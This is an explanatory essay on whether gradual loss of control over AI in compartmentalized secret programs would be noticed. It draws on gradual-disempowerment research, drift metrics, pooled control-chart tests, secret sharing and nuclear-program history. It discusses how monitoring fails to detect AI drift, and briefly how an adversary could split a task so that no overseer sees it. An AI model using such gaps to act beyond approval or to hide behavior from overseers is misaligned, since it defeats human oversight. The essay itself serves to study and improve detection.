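# Compartmentalization and whether anyone would see gradual loss of control over AI

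## What are compartmentalization and gradual loss of control over AI?

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing secret information so that each person gets only the part their work requires. Armies, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have long relied on it. Gradual loss of control over AI is a much newer idea from research on AI risk. It means that people lose influence over outcomes as they hand work and judgment to machines in many small steps, with no single moment when a machine seizes power. Both matter when a government runs AI inside many secret programs at once, as the United States has begun to do. A slow change spread over those programs might leave only a faint trace in each, and the people who see those traces may not be allowed to compare them, so it is unclear whether anyone on the inside would notice.

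### Need-to-know and compartments

In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classifying information. It defines three levels by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see secrets up to one of these levels.

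To get access to classified information, a person must have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information. A clearance alone therefore doesn't give someone access to everything at its level. Whoever holds the information is responsible for applying the last condition, called the need-to-know rule. Before sharing a document, the holder must confirm the recipient's identity, check that their clearance covers the document, and determine that their official duties require it.

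A compartment is a body of secret information with its own access list, closed to anyone not on the list, even people with the right clearance. The best-known American form is the special access program. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a group that follows government secrecy, describes it as a classified program with extra protections, such as special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover stories. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and their chief deputies may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small".

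The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has separate procedures for nominating a person to a program, admitting them with an "indoctrination briefing," and debriefing them when they leave. Admitting someone this way is informally called "reading them in." It does not give them access to every file, because an older Department of Defense regulation also applies need-to-know within special access programs.

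Suppose two people share a car to the same base. One is an analyst in a special access program that looks for mobile missile launchers in satellite images. The other plans supply flights in another special access program. Both hold Top Secret clearances, and both programs use copies of the same AI model, each on its own closed network. Over a year, the analyst notices that her team has more or less stopped overruling the model's labels, and the planner notices something similar with his flight schedules. They aren't allowed to discuss this in the car. Neither has been read into the other's program, and a vague suspicion doesn't give them an official need to know the other's secrets. Even the fact that both programs use this model may be secret. Each of them therefore sees only their own team growing comfortable with a tool.

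Classification policy aims to make it less likely that people or foreign nations will gain unauthorized access to government information and use it to do harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Compartments limit the damage when that fails, because a spy, a leaker or a captured officer can give away only what he knows. But they also limit what honest insiders know, so few of them can describe the agency's work as a whole, even if they want to warn somebody about it.

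Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, and agencies must make secrets available "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions. For most secrets, it is obvious who has a need to know, as when a pilot needs the route and a cook doesn't. But when a pattern appears only if two sets of records are compared, nobody has an obvious need to see both beforehand. To judge whether the flight planner needs the analyst's records, someone would already have to suspect what the two sets show together.

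The rules get around this for some overseers by attaching the need to know to a job instead of a task. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2013), since reissued, treats employees with legal, audit, investigative or oversight duties as having a need to know, although an access official still decides how much they must see. The Obama administration's order gives the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, a small body within the National Archives, access to special access programs across the agencies. For extraordinarily sensitive programs, the agency head may restrict that access to the director alone. The national security advisor may also ask an agency head for a briefing on any or all of the agency's programs. So only a few people may see into these programs from outside, and usually for a particular purpose.

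Under the order, facts that are harmless individually can also become secret when someone compiles them, if the compilation reveals an association that the single facts do not. Anyone who assembled records from many programs to look for a slow change would be building the kind of collection the rule is meant to guard.

Critics of such arrangements often use the word "stovepipe", which has two meanings. The older meaning is an organization in which information moves up and down one chain of command but never sideways to colleagues who might add to it. The journalist Seymour Hersh used the word differently in 2003, when he wrote that before the invasion of Iraq, officials passed raw intelligence reports straight to political leaders, bypassing the analysts who were supposed to vet them and might have rejected them. From here on, "stovepipe" has the older meaning.

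### How control could slip away without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument for the slow scenario at length. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people in order to run. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, clerks and soldiers can't neglect them entirely. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human labor and thought, that dependence ends, and people lose the leverage it gave them. Losses in one sphere then spread to others, since a company that no longer needs workers can spend its money on changing the law. Eventually people are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is how the paper defines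 disempowerment.

All of this can happen without any AI system plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a society can drift away from what people want while every AI system follows its local instructions exactly. The satellite program's model labels launchers well and the flight program's schedules are good, so a supervisor who checks each system against its own goals will find nothing wrong.

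They also consider the objection that people would notice a gradual loss of control and coordinate to stop it. "Not necessarily", they reply, because pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so pressure in one area undermines defenses in another. This is a good reply about stopping the process but a weaker one about noticing it, although they add that fast growth and apparent prosperity could hide a loss of relative influence. Secrecy is a more mundane reason people might not notice. The evidence may exist in separate places, with nobody allowed access to all of them.

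The military version of the idea is clearer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, under the heading "Erosion of Control", how organizations that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that refuse. As the work speeds up, keeping pace takes still more AI. At first the systems write emails, later they run projects and departments, and eventually they manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the machines off becomes ever more expensive. An army cannot easily give up AI, because a force without it would lose to one that has it. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each saving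 some time or money.

A bad decision normally raises the alarm, but people can gradually lose control over AI without one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and the product of many agents, with no single culprit or defining event. It describes small disruptions that weaken a system until something triggers its failure. The paper's precedent is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American stock indices fell and rebounded within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. One large sell order set off the crash and high-frequency trading programs amplified it, but the shift to automated trading behind it had taken years. Chin concedes that nobody lost their autonomy as a result. The crash was also easier to detect than loss of control in secret programs would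 be, because it showed up in public prices, which those programs don't have, and regulators could investigate it across the whole market afterwards.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the sensing can fail through bias, lagging indicators, or measurements too coarse to catch the change. The paper also stresses that control is relative to a person or group and to a level. In a compartmentalized department, each program manager may be firmly in control of her own program while the department above her, which sees only that every program meets its targets, is losing control of what the programs do in combination. Enough disruption can also cause people to lose control without an AI gaining it.

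### Would people stand by?

Jedlička (2026) disputes the slow scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues, along with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, treat society as passive. In his reading, the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas real societies push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform slide into "global and permanent" disempowerment unlikely. He instead expects branching paths, many involving conflict. People may even revolt before the technology arrives and so change its course, which is what he means by "social singularity."

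Kulveit and colleagues could reply with an argument from their own paper. The threat of unrest restrains governments partly because human police and soldiers can refuse orders. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it builds, and would depend less on anyone's willingness to obey. Jedlička knows this argument and thinks the paper relies on it too heavily given how briefly it is discussed. He has a point, since the argument assumes a capability that is still mostly a forecast. But he makes two large concessions, that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest interrupts it, and that past success at self-correction guarantees nothing when the other party is cognitively superior.

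A more modest reply seems stronger for secret programs. As Jedlička describes it, organized resistance grows when people form a view of what is happening to them and then act on it together. The Luddites could see the looms, but a public that cannot see how much judgment the armed forces have handed to AI has little on which to base a view. Insiders who see a piece of it may not pool what they know, let alone form a movement. People could still anticipate problems and oppose military AI on principle, which might slow adoption across the board but would not show which programs had drifted, or how far. His account also includes forces that need no public awareness, such as differing national institutions and early choices that become hard to reverse. Those could send secret programs down different paths in different countries without alerting anybody. The critique therefore weakens the gradual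 scenario for society at large but leaves it mostly intact for secret programs.

### Three kinds of drift and a test of visibility

Drift is a slow change in what a system does, made of steps that are each too small to raise an alarm. In a program that uses AI, at least three things can drift, and each has to be measured separately.

One is the model's own behavior. A supplier updates it, someone rewrites its standing instructions, or it accumulates notes from earlier work, and it begins to answer the same question differently. Chin and colleagues cite a recent list of seven warning signs of lost control that includes this kind of drift. To measure it, a program would keep a fixed set of *N* test cases, run them when the model arrives and again every month, and compute

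$$d_t = \frac{\text{cases answered differently in month } t \text{ than at the start}}{N}$$

Because these models answer with some randomness, *d* will not be zero even if nothing has changed. The program has to run the starting test several times to measure how much disagreement is normal. The test cases must also stay the same, or a change in the world will look like a change in the model.

Another is the share of decisions that humans still make:

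$$h_t = \frac{\text{decisions that a person made or changed in month } t}{\text{all decisions in month } t}$$

Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar measure for the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. It is hard to define what counts as a decision. If the flight planner approves 400 schedules in an hour, he has decided very little, so the formula leaves out bare approvals. A falling *h* is also ambiguous, since a team may overrule the model less because it has stopped paying attention or because the model has improved. One way to tell is to plant a few schedules with known errors and count how many the staff catch.

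The last is people's ability to do without the AI. This is the lost skill in Hendrycks and colleagues' account, and no log of daily work will contain it. Someone has to switch the system off for an exercise and see how the team copes:

$$r_t = \frac{\text{team's output without the AI in month } t}{\text{its output in the same exercise before the AI arrived}}$$

The denominator is hard to obtain because a program that didn't run the exercise before adopting the AI can't go back and run it. Within a few years, the people who remember the old way of working will have left.

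The three numbers need not change together. A model that nobody has touched since delivery can keep *d* at its normal level for years while *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the staff forget how to read an image unaided. A program that tests only its model would then accurately report no drift. Regular drills could also keep *r* near 1 in a team that leaves almost every routine decision to the machine. The human share and the human ability matter most for gradual loss of control, but they are probably what a technical team is least likely to measure.

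Having a quantity to measure is still some way from anyone seeing the change. Drift is visible only if three things are true:

1. Someone records it.
2. Someone may combine the records from the different programs.
3. That person can recognize what the combined records show.

Permission to combine information matters because a shift that looks like noise in each program can be unmistakable in the total. Need-to-know mainly affects this second condition, but meeting it alone achieves little. For example, the order gives the director of the Information Security Oversight Office access to special access programs across the government, which almost no one else has. But that access is for the functions of his office, which concern whether agencies classify and protect information properly. He could read both the analyst's and the planner's files and find every page correctly marked. To recognize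 drift, he would need figures from earlier years to compare with, some idea of what such a change looks like, and a reason to look for it.

The order of the conditions also matters. Once a government decides that someone should look, it can grant a clearance within months and teach that person what to look for, but it can't recover a measurement that nobody took. If the satellite program logs every label that the analyst's team overrules, but the flight program stores only the final schedules, a reviewer with full access to both can tell how human judgment fared in the satellite program but has to guess about the flight program.

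## How can a change be invisible in every part and plain in the whole?

If every program keeps good records, the first condition for seeing drift holds. How much people miss by keeping those records separate depends on the kind of change. It might be so small in each program that it passes for ordinary variation, or it might consist entirely of work moving from one program to another, with each program itself unchanged. Cryptographers have even built systems in which an incomplete set of parts contains no information about the whole.

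### Small shifts in many compartments

Suppose a department has 25 compartments, each of which logs 1,000 AI actions a month. Normally, 2.0% of these actions are out of scope, meaning the AI did something its task didn't call for, such as opening an unrelated file. One month, the rate rises to 2.5% in every compartment.

In a single compartment, that means about 25 out-of-scope actions instead of 20. But chance alone moves the count by nearly as much. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical gap between the rate in a sample and the true rate:

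$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. The rise of 0.5 points is only 1.13 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large in about one month in eight.

Factories use the same formula to decide when a batch has too many faulty parts. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the common version, with alarm limits three standard errors above and below the normal rate. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, in a statistics software manual, also describes how to calculate the limits from a chosen probability of false alarm. Suppose each compartment accepts a false alarm in 0.1% of months and watches only for rises. Its limit is 3.09 standard errors above normal, or 3.37%, so the alarm goes off at 34 out-of-scope actions. With the true rate at 2.5%, that happens in about 4% of months.

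A pooled test applies the same rule to the combined data of all the compartments:

| | One compartment | All 25 pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Expected out-of-scope actions at 2.0% | 20 | 500 |
| Expected out-of-scope actions at 2.5% | 25 | 625 |
| Standard error at 2.0% | 0.44 points | 0.089 points |
| Alarm limit | 3.37% | 2.27% |
| Chance of an alarm after the rise | about 4% | about 99% |

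Pooling works because the signal grows faster than the noise. With 25 times as many actions, the expected increase is 25 times as large, 125 actions instead of 5. The random swing in the count grows only fivefold, from 4.4 actions to 22, because lucky and unlucky compartments partly offset each other. The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows with the square root of the amount of data:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{SE} = (p_1 - p_0)\sqrt{\frac{n}{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

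The same 0.5 points that were 1.13 standard errors in one compartment are 5.65 in the pool.

Some compartments may still raise alarms. If each has a 4% chance of doing so in a given month, the chance that at least one of the 25 does is about 63%. (These figures use the normal approximation, which overstates the chance of an alarm when counts are small. With exact counts, the threshold has to be 36 out-of-scope actions to keep false alarms under 0.1% per compartment, which cuts each compartment's chance of an alarm to about 2% and the chance of at least one to roughly 40%.) But the security officer who gets the alarm sees one bad month in one program, and the count will probably be back under the limit the next month. She finds a few odd file requests and closes the case as a local fluke. To see the wider change, she would need to know that alarms now come about once a month across the department,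 whereas chance would produce one every 40 months. Someone could discover this by collecting just a yes or no from each compartment, if that were allowed.

A single compartment can also collect data for longer. After 25 months it will have logged 25,000 actions of its own, and testing them together gives the same 99% chance of detecting the shift that the pool has in one month. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests long-running studies of this sort for military AI. So for small, steady shifts, isolation mainly delays detection. A two-year delay is long, though, if people are meanwhile forgetting how to do the work themselves.

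Something similar happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers on August 5, 2025. Users complained, but their complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal feedback. Two more bugs followed in late August. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the result looked like random decline. The company opened an investigation only when the complaints persisted and grew more frequent. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, a mild commercial version of need-to-know. The bigger obstacle was that Anthropic's own tests of the service missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Pooling the results of those tests would not have revealed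 it.

### A change in where the work goes

For a second illustration, take two programs. People make 90% of the decisions in program A and 10% in program B, and neither figure ever changes. At first, A handles 80% of the department's work and B handles 20%, so the human share *h* for the whole department is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Then work moves, until A handles 20% and B handles 80%:

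$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

People used to make about three quarters of the department's decisions and now make about a quarter, though nobody in either program has changed how they work.

A manager in one of the 25 compartments could have found the rise by logging for long enough, but the manager of program A can track her team's human share for a decade and correctly report that it is still 90%. She will notice that she has less work, but she has no reason to connect that with control over AI, because she doesn't know where the work went or how program B handles it. A reviewer who could see both programs would need only each one's volume of work and human share. However, reviewers don't usually ask for the human share, and the volume of work may be secret.

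More generally, let *w* be each program's share of the work and *h* its human share, both at the start, and let Δ stand for the change in a quantity. The change in the department's human share *H* is then

$$\Delta H = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta h_i + \sum_i h_i\,\Delta w_i + \sum_i \Delta w_i\,\Delta h_i$$

The first sum measures change within the programs, the second measures change in the mix of work, and the third measures the extra effect when a program's habits and size change together. In the example, the first and third are zero and the second is 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.48. The parts can also move in the opposite direction from the whole. If people in both programs took back a few decisions, and their shares rose to 92% and 12%, the department's figure would still fall to 28%.

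This has happened on a large scale in American manufacturing. Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, studied the labor share, the part of the value a factory adds that goes to its workers. In US manufacturing as a whole it fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while in the typical plant it rose by more than 3 points. Kehrig and Vincent needed confidential census records on individual plants to work out why. The main cause was plants whose own labor share fell as they grew, which is the third sum in the formula, so the decline wasn't purely a change of mix, and people in those plants could have seen something. But the drop in a low-share plant was usually temporary. Its labor share recovered within five to eight years while other plants took its place, so someone working there would have seen a dip and a recovery even as the national figure kept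 falling.

There is some reason to expect work to move toward the more automated programs. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that where organizations make AI easy to deploy without strengthening human authority over it, tasks will flow to a small number of highly efficient AI systems. The prediction is plausible because a department under pressure will send its next task wherever tasks get done fastest. For software operations, the paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions that AI starts and how often people override them. These measures are sensible, but a program that applied them only to itself would miss the movement of work between programs.

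Data on how people use Claude show both kinds of change. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates how much the AI decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool that can work alone for long stretches, score on average 0.37 points higher than sessions in the company's chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more on the same kind of task, and a third from a different mix of tasks. For example, the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation, while the median Claude Code session that produces one takes a single human prompt. These figures don't track a trend, but if users move from chat to Claude Code, the average score will rise even if neither product changes. A reviewer who sorted the data by product would see a change of mix, while one who sorted by task would mostly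 see more delegation. Whether a change appears within the parts therefore depends on how the parts are divided, and compartments are divided by what must be kept secret rather than by the kind of work.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations, far too rarely for any one user to see a trend. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, milder and severe cases together became more common. This was partly because risky subjects took up more of the sample, but the rate within those subjects rose as well. The researchers couldn't rule out that the people who leave ratings had changed, which would be another change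 in the sample's makeup, but one they couldn't observe. Users also rated these interactions more favorably than average, so a company that waited for complaints might have concluded that things were going well.

The human share can fall without people losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. The department at 26% may be safe if someone can still move the work back to program A. But it would be better for its leaders to choose 26% than to end up there without knowing.

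### When the parts carry no information

In both illustrations, the insiders had some evidence, either a slightly higher count or a shrinking workload. We can also construct cases where they have none. Suppose three compartments each hold a 0 or a 1, every combination is equally likely, and all that matters is parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who has seen two of the digits, say a 1 and a 0, knows that there are either one or two 1s, depending on the third digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She knows no more about the parity than someone who has seen none of the digits.

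*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) turned this into a practical method. The paper opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists on a secret project who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462, one for each group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative splits a number into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them reveal it, while *k* − 1 pieces leave it "completely undetermined".

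The simplest version, with *k* = 2, uses a straight line. To split the secret 7, someone picks a random slope, say 5, and computes 7 + 5*x* for each person's number *x*. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, as hours do on a clock, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1. Person 1 gets 1, person 2 gets 6, and person 3 gets 0. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the secret at *x* = 0. But person 2 alone can draw a line from her point to any candidate secret. If the secret were 3, for example, the slope would be 7, since 3 + 14 = 17, which wraps to 6. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so her piece doesn't make any secret more likely than another. With ordinary numbers that don't wrap, the slope couldn't be chosen evenly from all the possibilities, and the size of a piece could reveal something about the secret. For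 larger *k*, the method uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

If drift worked like this, no insider could detect it from their own records. Real drift is rarely so extreme, because secret sharing depends on someone adding carefully chosen randomness to hide the total. An adversary might split up a task that way on purpose, but gradual loss of control doesn't need an adversary. In ordinary cases the parts add up to the whole, so a department's out-of-scope rate can rise only if it rises in at least one compartment or work moves to compartments where it was already higher. Either change leaves a trace, however faint. Physical dangers can come closer to the extreme, as when workers store uranium on two sides of a wall and each side looks safe alone, but the two together are not.

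With AI, the nearest natural equivalent is probably a change in timing. Suppose a department's two programs each let the AI act without approval on 30 of the 300 working days in a year. If the days are unrelated, they will overlap on about 3 days a year. If both programs then start responding to the same trigger, all 30 days will coincide. Each program's log will still show 30 ordinary days, and a reviewer who adds the two totals will get 60, as before. Only someone who compares the dates in the two logs will notice that the department now has 30 days a year, up from about 3, on which nobody approves anything in either program.

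### What the pooled test assumes

Pooling adds counts together, so every compartment has to count the same thing. Suppose five of the 25 compartments start logging blocked out-of-scope attempts as well as successful ones, and their recorded rate goes from 2.0% to 4.5%. The department's rate rises to 2.5%, as it did in the real drift, although the AI's behavior hasn't changed. A reviewer with only the total would raise a false alarm. If she also had the 25 separate rates, she could see that only five had jumped and ask those compartments what they had changed.

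The test also assumes that someone knows the normal rate. The University of Minnesota Morris page distinguishes between charts that take their limits from the data and charts that use a preset standard, and this choice matters a great deal for detecting drift. If the department has to estimate the normal rate from a single earlier month, both months contain noise, and the chance of detecting the rise drops from 99% to about 75%. A moving baseline is much worse. Suppose the rate creeps from 2.0% to 2.5% over ten months, and the department compares each month with the one before. Each step is 0.05 points, about 0.4 standard errors even in the pooled data, and would set off the alarm about 0.4% of the time. The department could pool everything, test every month and still miss nearly all of the drift, because each month's slightly higher rate becomes the baseline for the next.

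A fixed baseline is hard to maintain. Sharma and colleagues used rated interactions to study change over time because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats only for a limited time, and they warn that people who leave ratings may not be typical. The mix of work also varies with the calendar. In the June 2026 data, personal conversations rose from around 35% of chat and office use on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Work in secret programs presumably varies too, with exercises and budget deadlines, so comparing a quiet month with a busy one could hide real drift or suggest drift that didn't happen.

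The square-root rule holds only if the random swings in different compartments are independent, which is doubtful if they all run the same model. Suppose a shared cause, such as a busy season, typically moves every compartment's rate up or down together by 0.2 points a month. Those swings don't cancel out, however many compartments there are. If the alarm limit allows for them, the pooled test's chance of detecting the rise falls from 99% to roughly 22%. Adding months of data would improve that chance, but adding compartments would barely help.

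Finally, the shift has to be spread across the compartments and go in the same direction. If the rate jumps from 2% to 5% in one compartment and stays at 2% in the other 24, the original figures almost reverse. The local alarm goes off about 99% of the time and the pooled alarm about 5%, because the other compartments dilute the change. Anthropic ran into a version of this in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, including one that reduced how hard the model thought by default and another that made it lose track of its earlier reasoning. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Engineers had to break the total down again to find the causes.

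The pooled test does even worse when compartments shift in opposite directions. Suppose the rate rises to 2.5% in 12 compartments, falls to 1.5% in another 12 and stays the same in the last. The expected total is still 500 out-of-scope actions a month, so the test's chance of raising an alarm falls from 99% to 0.1%, which is its false alarm rate when nothing has changed. If the rises are in programs that help choose targets and the falls are in programs that process invoices, the total hides an important change.

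A different test can often detect changes that offset each other in the total. The reviewer measures how far each compartment is from its normal rate in standard errors, squares the distances so that rises and falls don't cancel, and adds them up. By chance alone, the sum for 25 compartments averages about 25 and exceeds 52.6 only 0.1% of the time. With the 24 opposing shifts, it averages about 56 and exceeds that threshold in roughly 56% of months. To run this test, however, the reviewer needs a separate figure from every compartment, not just the department's total.

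## What did need-to-know hide in nuclear programs?

Nuclear programs have worked under need-to-know rules since the Second World War, and enough of their history is now public to test the three conditions for visibility on real cases. A wartime uranium plant, the American nuclear war plan and a Soviet reactor design all had dangers that came largely from how their parts combined. People inside each program had the facts that would have revealed the danger, but they either couldn't put those facts together or put them together and saw nothing wrong.

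### Uranium on both sides of a wall

During World War II, the US Army divided the work of making an atomic bomb between several sites. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the explosive form of uranium, uranium-235, from the much more common uranium-238. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a memoir of his wartime work, the physicist Richard Feynman says that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. He says the workers under them didn't know what they were making.

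Around 1944, Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained. Instructions from Los Alamos didn't help, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting the plant himself. There he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. "Won't it explode?" he asked. As Feynman tells it, the Army took the alarm that followed as proof that it should never have let any information into the plant.

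The Army had thought about the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But it didn't know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium when the uranium is in water.

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, two or three new neutrons fly out. The reaction sustains itself if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus before it escapes or something else absorbs it. New neutrons move fast, but slow ones are hundreds of times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus in their path. Water slows neutrons well because its hydrogen nuclei weigh about as much as a neutron. A neutron loses half its energy on average when it hits one, and about 18 such collisions slow it to the pace of the atoms around it. It would take about 2,000 collisions with uranium nuclei, which are far heavier, to slow it as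 much.

Feynman first says that a chain reaction in water needs less than a tenth of the usual amount of uranium, then corrects himself to a hundredth. By modern values it is nearer a sixtieth, since a bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms and a solution surrounded by more water needs less than one. A solution wouldn't explode like a bomb, but it could give off a burst of radiation that kills people nearby.

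J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. One group at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. When Feynman brought the results to Oak Ridge, he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes in another room on the other side of the same wall.

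An example with made-up numbers shows why the wall matters. Suppose that for every 1,000 neutrons in one store, the next round of splitting produces 900 in the same store and 150 in the store next door. If only one store is full, its neutrons decrease by a tenth every round and the reaction dies out, so a safety officer who tested each store while the other was empty would pass both. If both are full, each store gets 900 neutrons from its own uranium and 150 from its neighbor's, for a total of 1,050. The number then grows by 5% a round and is about 130 times as large after 100 rounds, which take far less than a second.

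The managers at Oak Ridge didn't recognize the danger because the Army kept the physics at Los Alamos, so they didn't know what to look for. They could presumably find out what was in each room, and nothing in the memoir suggests that they couldn't enter both. Segrè knew the physics and still missed part of the danger on his first visit, so a reviewer also needs to see the layout of the whole plant. He discovered the problem by accident, when he came to correct some measurements. If the assays had been right, he would have had no reason to visit.

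Other histories don't settle whether it happened exactly this way. *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility*, a short history from the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge, says that research on the problem for the site's gaseous diffusion process began in late 1945, but it doesn't mention either man's visit. The physics is sound, but the dialogue depends on the memory of a man who loved a good story and may have embellished it.

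### Should workers know the physics or only the rules?

Staff could reduce the danger fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and leaving more space between the boxes. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell them to do this without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow rules they didn't understand. He added, using words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

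The colonel had a reasonable case, because anyone who learned how much uranium could safely sit together had learned something about how to build a bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos talked far more freely than people at Oak Ridge, and one of them was the spy Klaus Fuchs. But rules alone would have protected the plant poorly. The most obvious rule, a limit on the number of boxes in a room, would have allowed the boxes in the two rooms on either side of the wall. Someone could have written a better rule that counted neighboring rooms, but they would also have had to think of the floor above and the cart in the corridor. Once the Oak Ridge engineers knew the reason for the rules, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

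The engineers still missed a fault in their plans for a new plant, which they showed Feynman some months later. No single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous accumulation. Feynman couldn't read the drawings and didn't want to admit it, so he pointed at a symbol that might have been a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he had found a problem. An outsider's naive question had exposed the fault, though by his own account this was pure luck.

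Understanding the physics wasn't enough to keep people safe either. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents*, describes four accidents at Los Alamos between July 1945 and May 1946, all among people who knew more about chain reactions than almost anyone. In the last, the physicist Louis Slotin offered to demonstrate an assembly "in about two minutes." With seven other people in or near the room, he lowered half of a beryllium shell over a plutonium core by hand. The shell came too close, and the radiation killed him. Malenfant concludes that rules alone won't prevent accidents, but that formal procedures and independent review make them less likely. The reviewer should have laboratory experience of similar work, which makes the recognition condition a job requirement.

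The colonel's choice was therefore narrower than it looked. Workers who understand a danger can handle cases that the rules don't mention, but people can also become too comfortable with the danger, and rules can restrain them. The Oak Ridge physicist Dixon Callihan combined understanding with restraint. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, Slotin taught him to stack the material by hand a few weeks before the fatal accident, and Callihan returned to Oak Ridge and designed a facility with remote controls in a shielded area.

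### The nuclear war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan set out which American weapons would strike which targets in a nuclear war. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, ranks such plans among the government's most closely guarded secrets. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, a group of military officers, wrote the plan under several layers of written guidance. In one layer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff specified how much damage an attack must do to its targets, according to *Strategic Weapons*, a study by GAO, Congress's audit office.

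From the 1960s through the 1980s, presidents tried to guide military planners toward options short of an all-out attack. According to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), a 1974 directive told commanders to prepare a range of attacks from limited to major, but no civilians scrutinized the officers who turned such guidance into targets. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) reports that very few people in the White House or Congress ever read the plan, and fewer still understood how the planners translated presidential guidance into a number of warheads.

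In 1974, the Joint Chiefs offered Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, a "limited" response to a Soviet invasion of Iran. The plan called for firing 200 nuclear weapons at the southern Soviet Union. Kissinger screamed at them, asking if they were out of their minds, according to *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility of nuclear war*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

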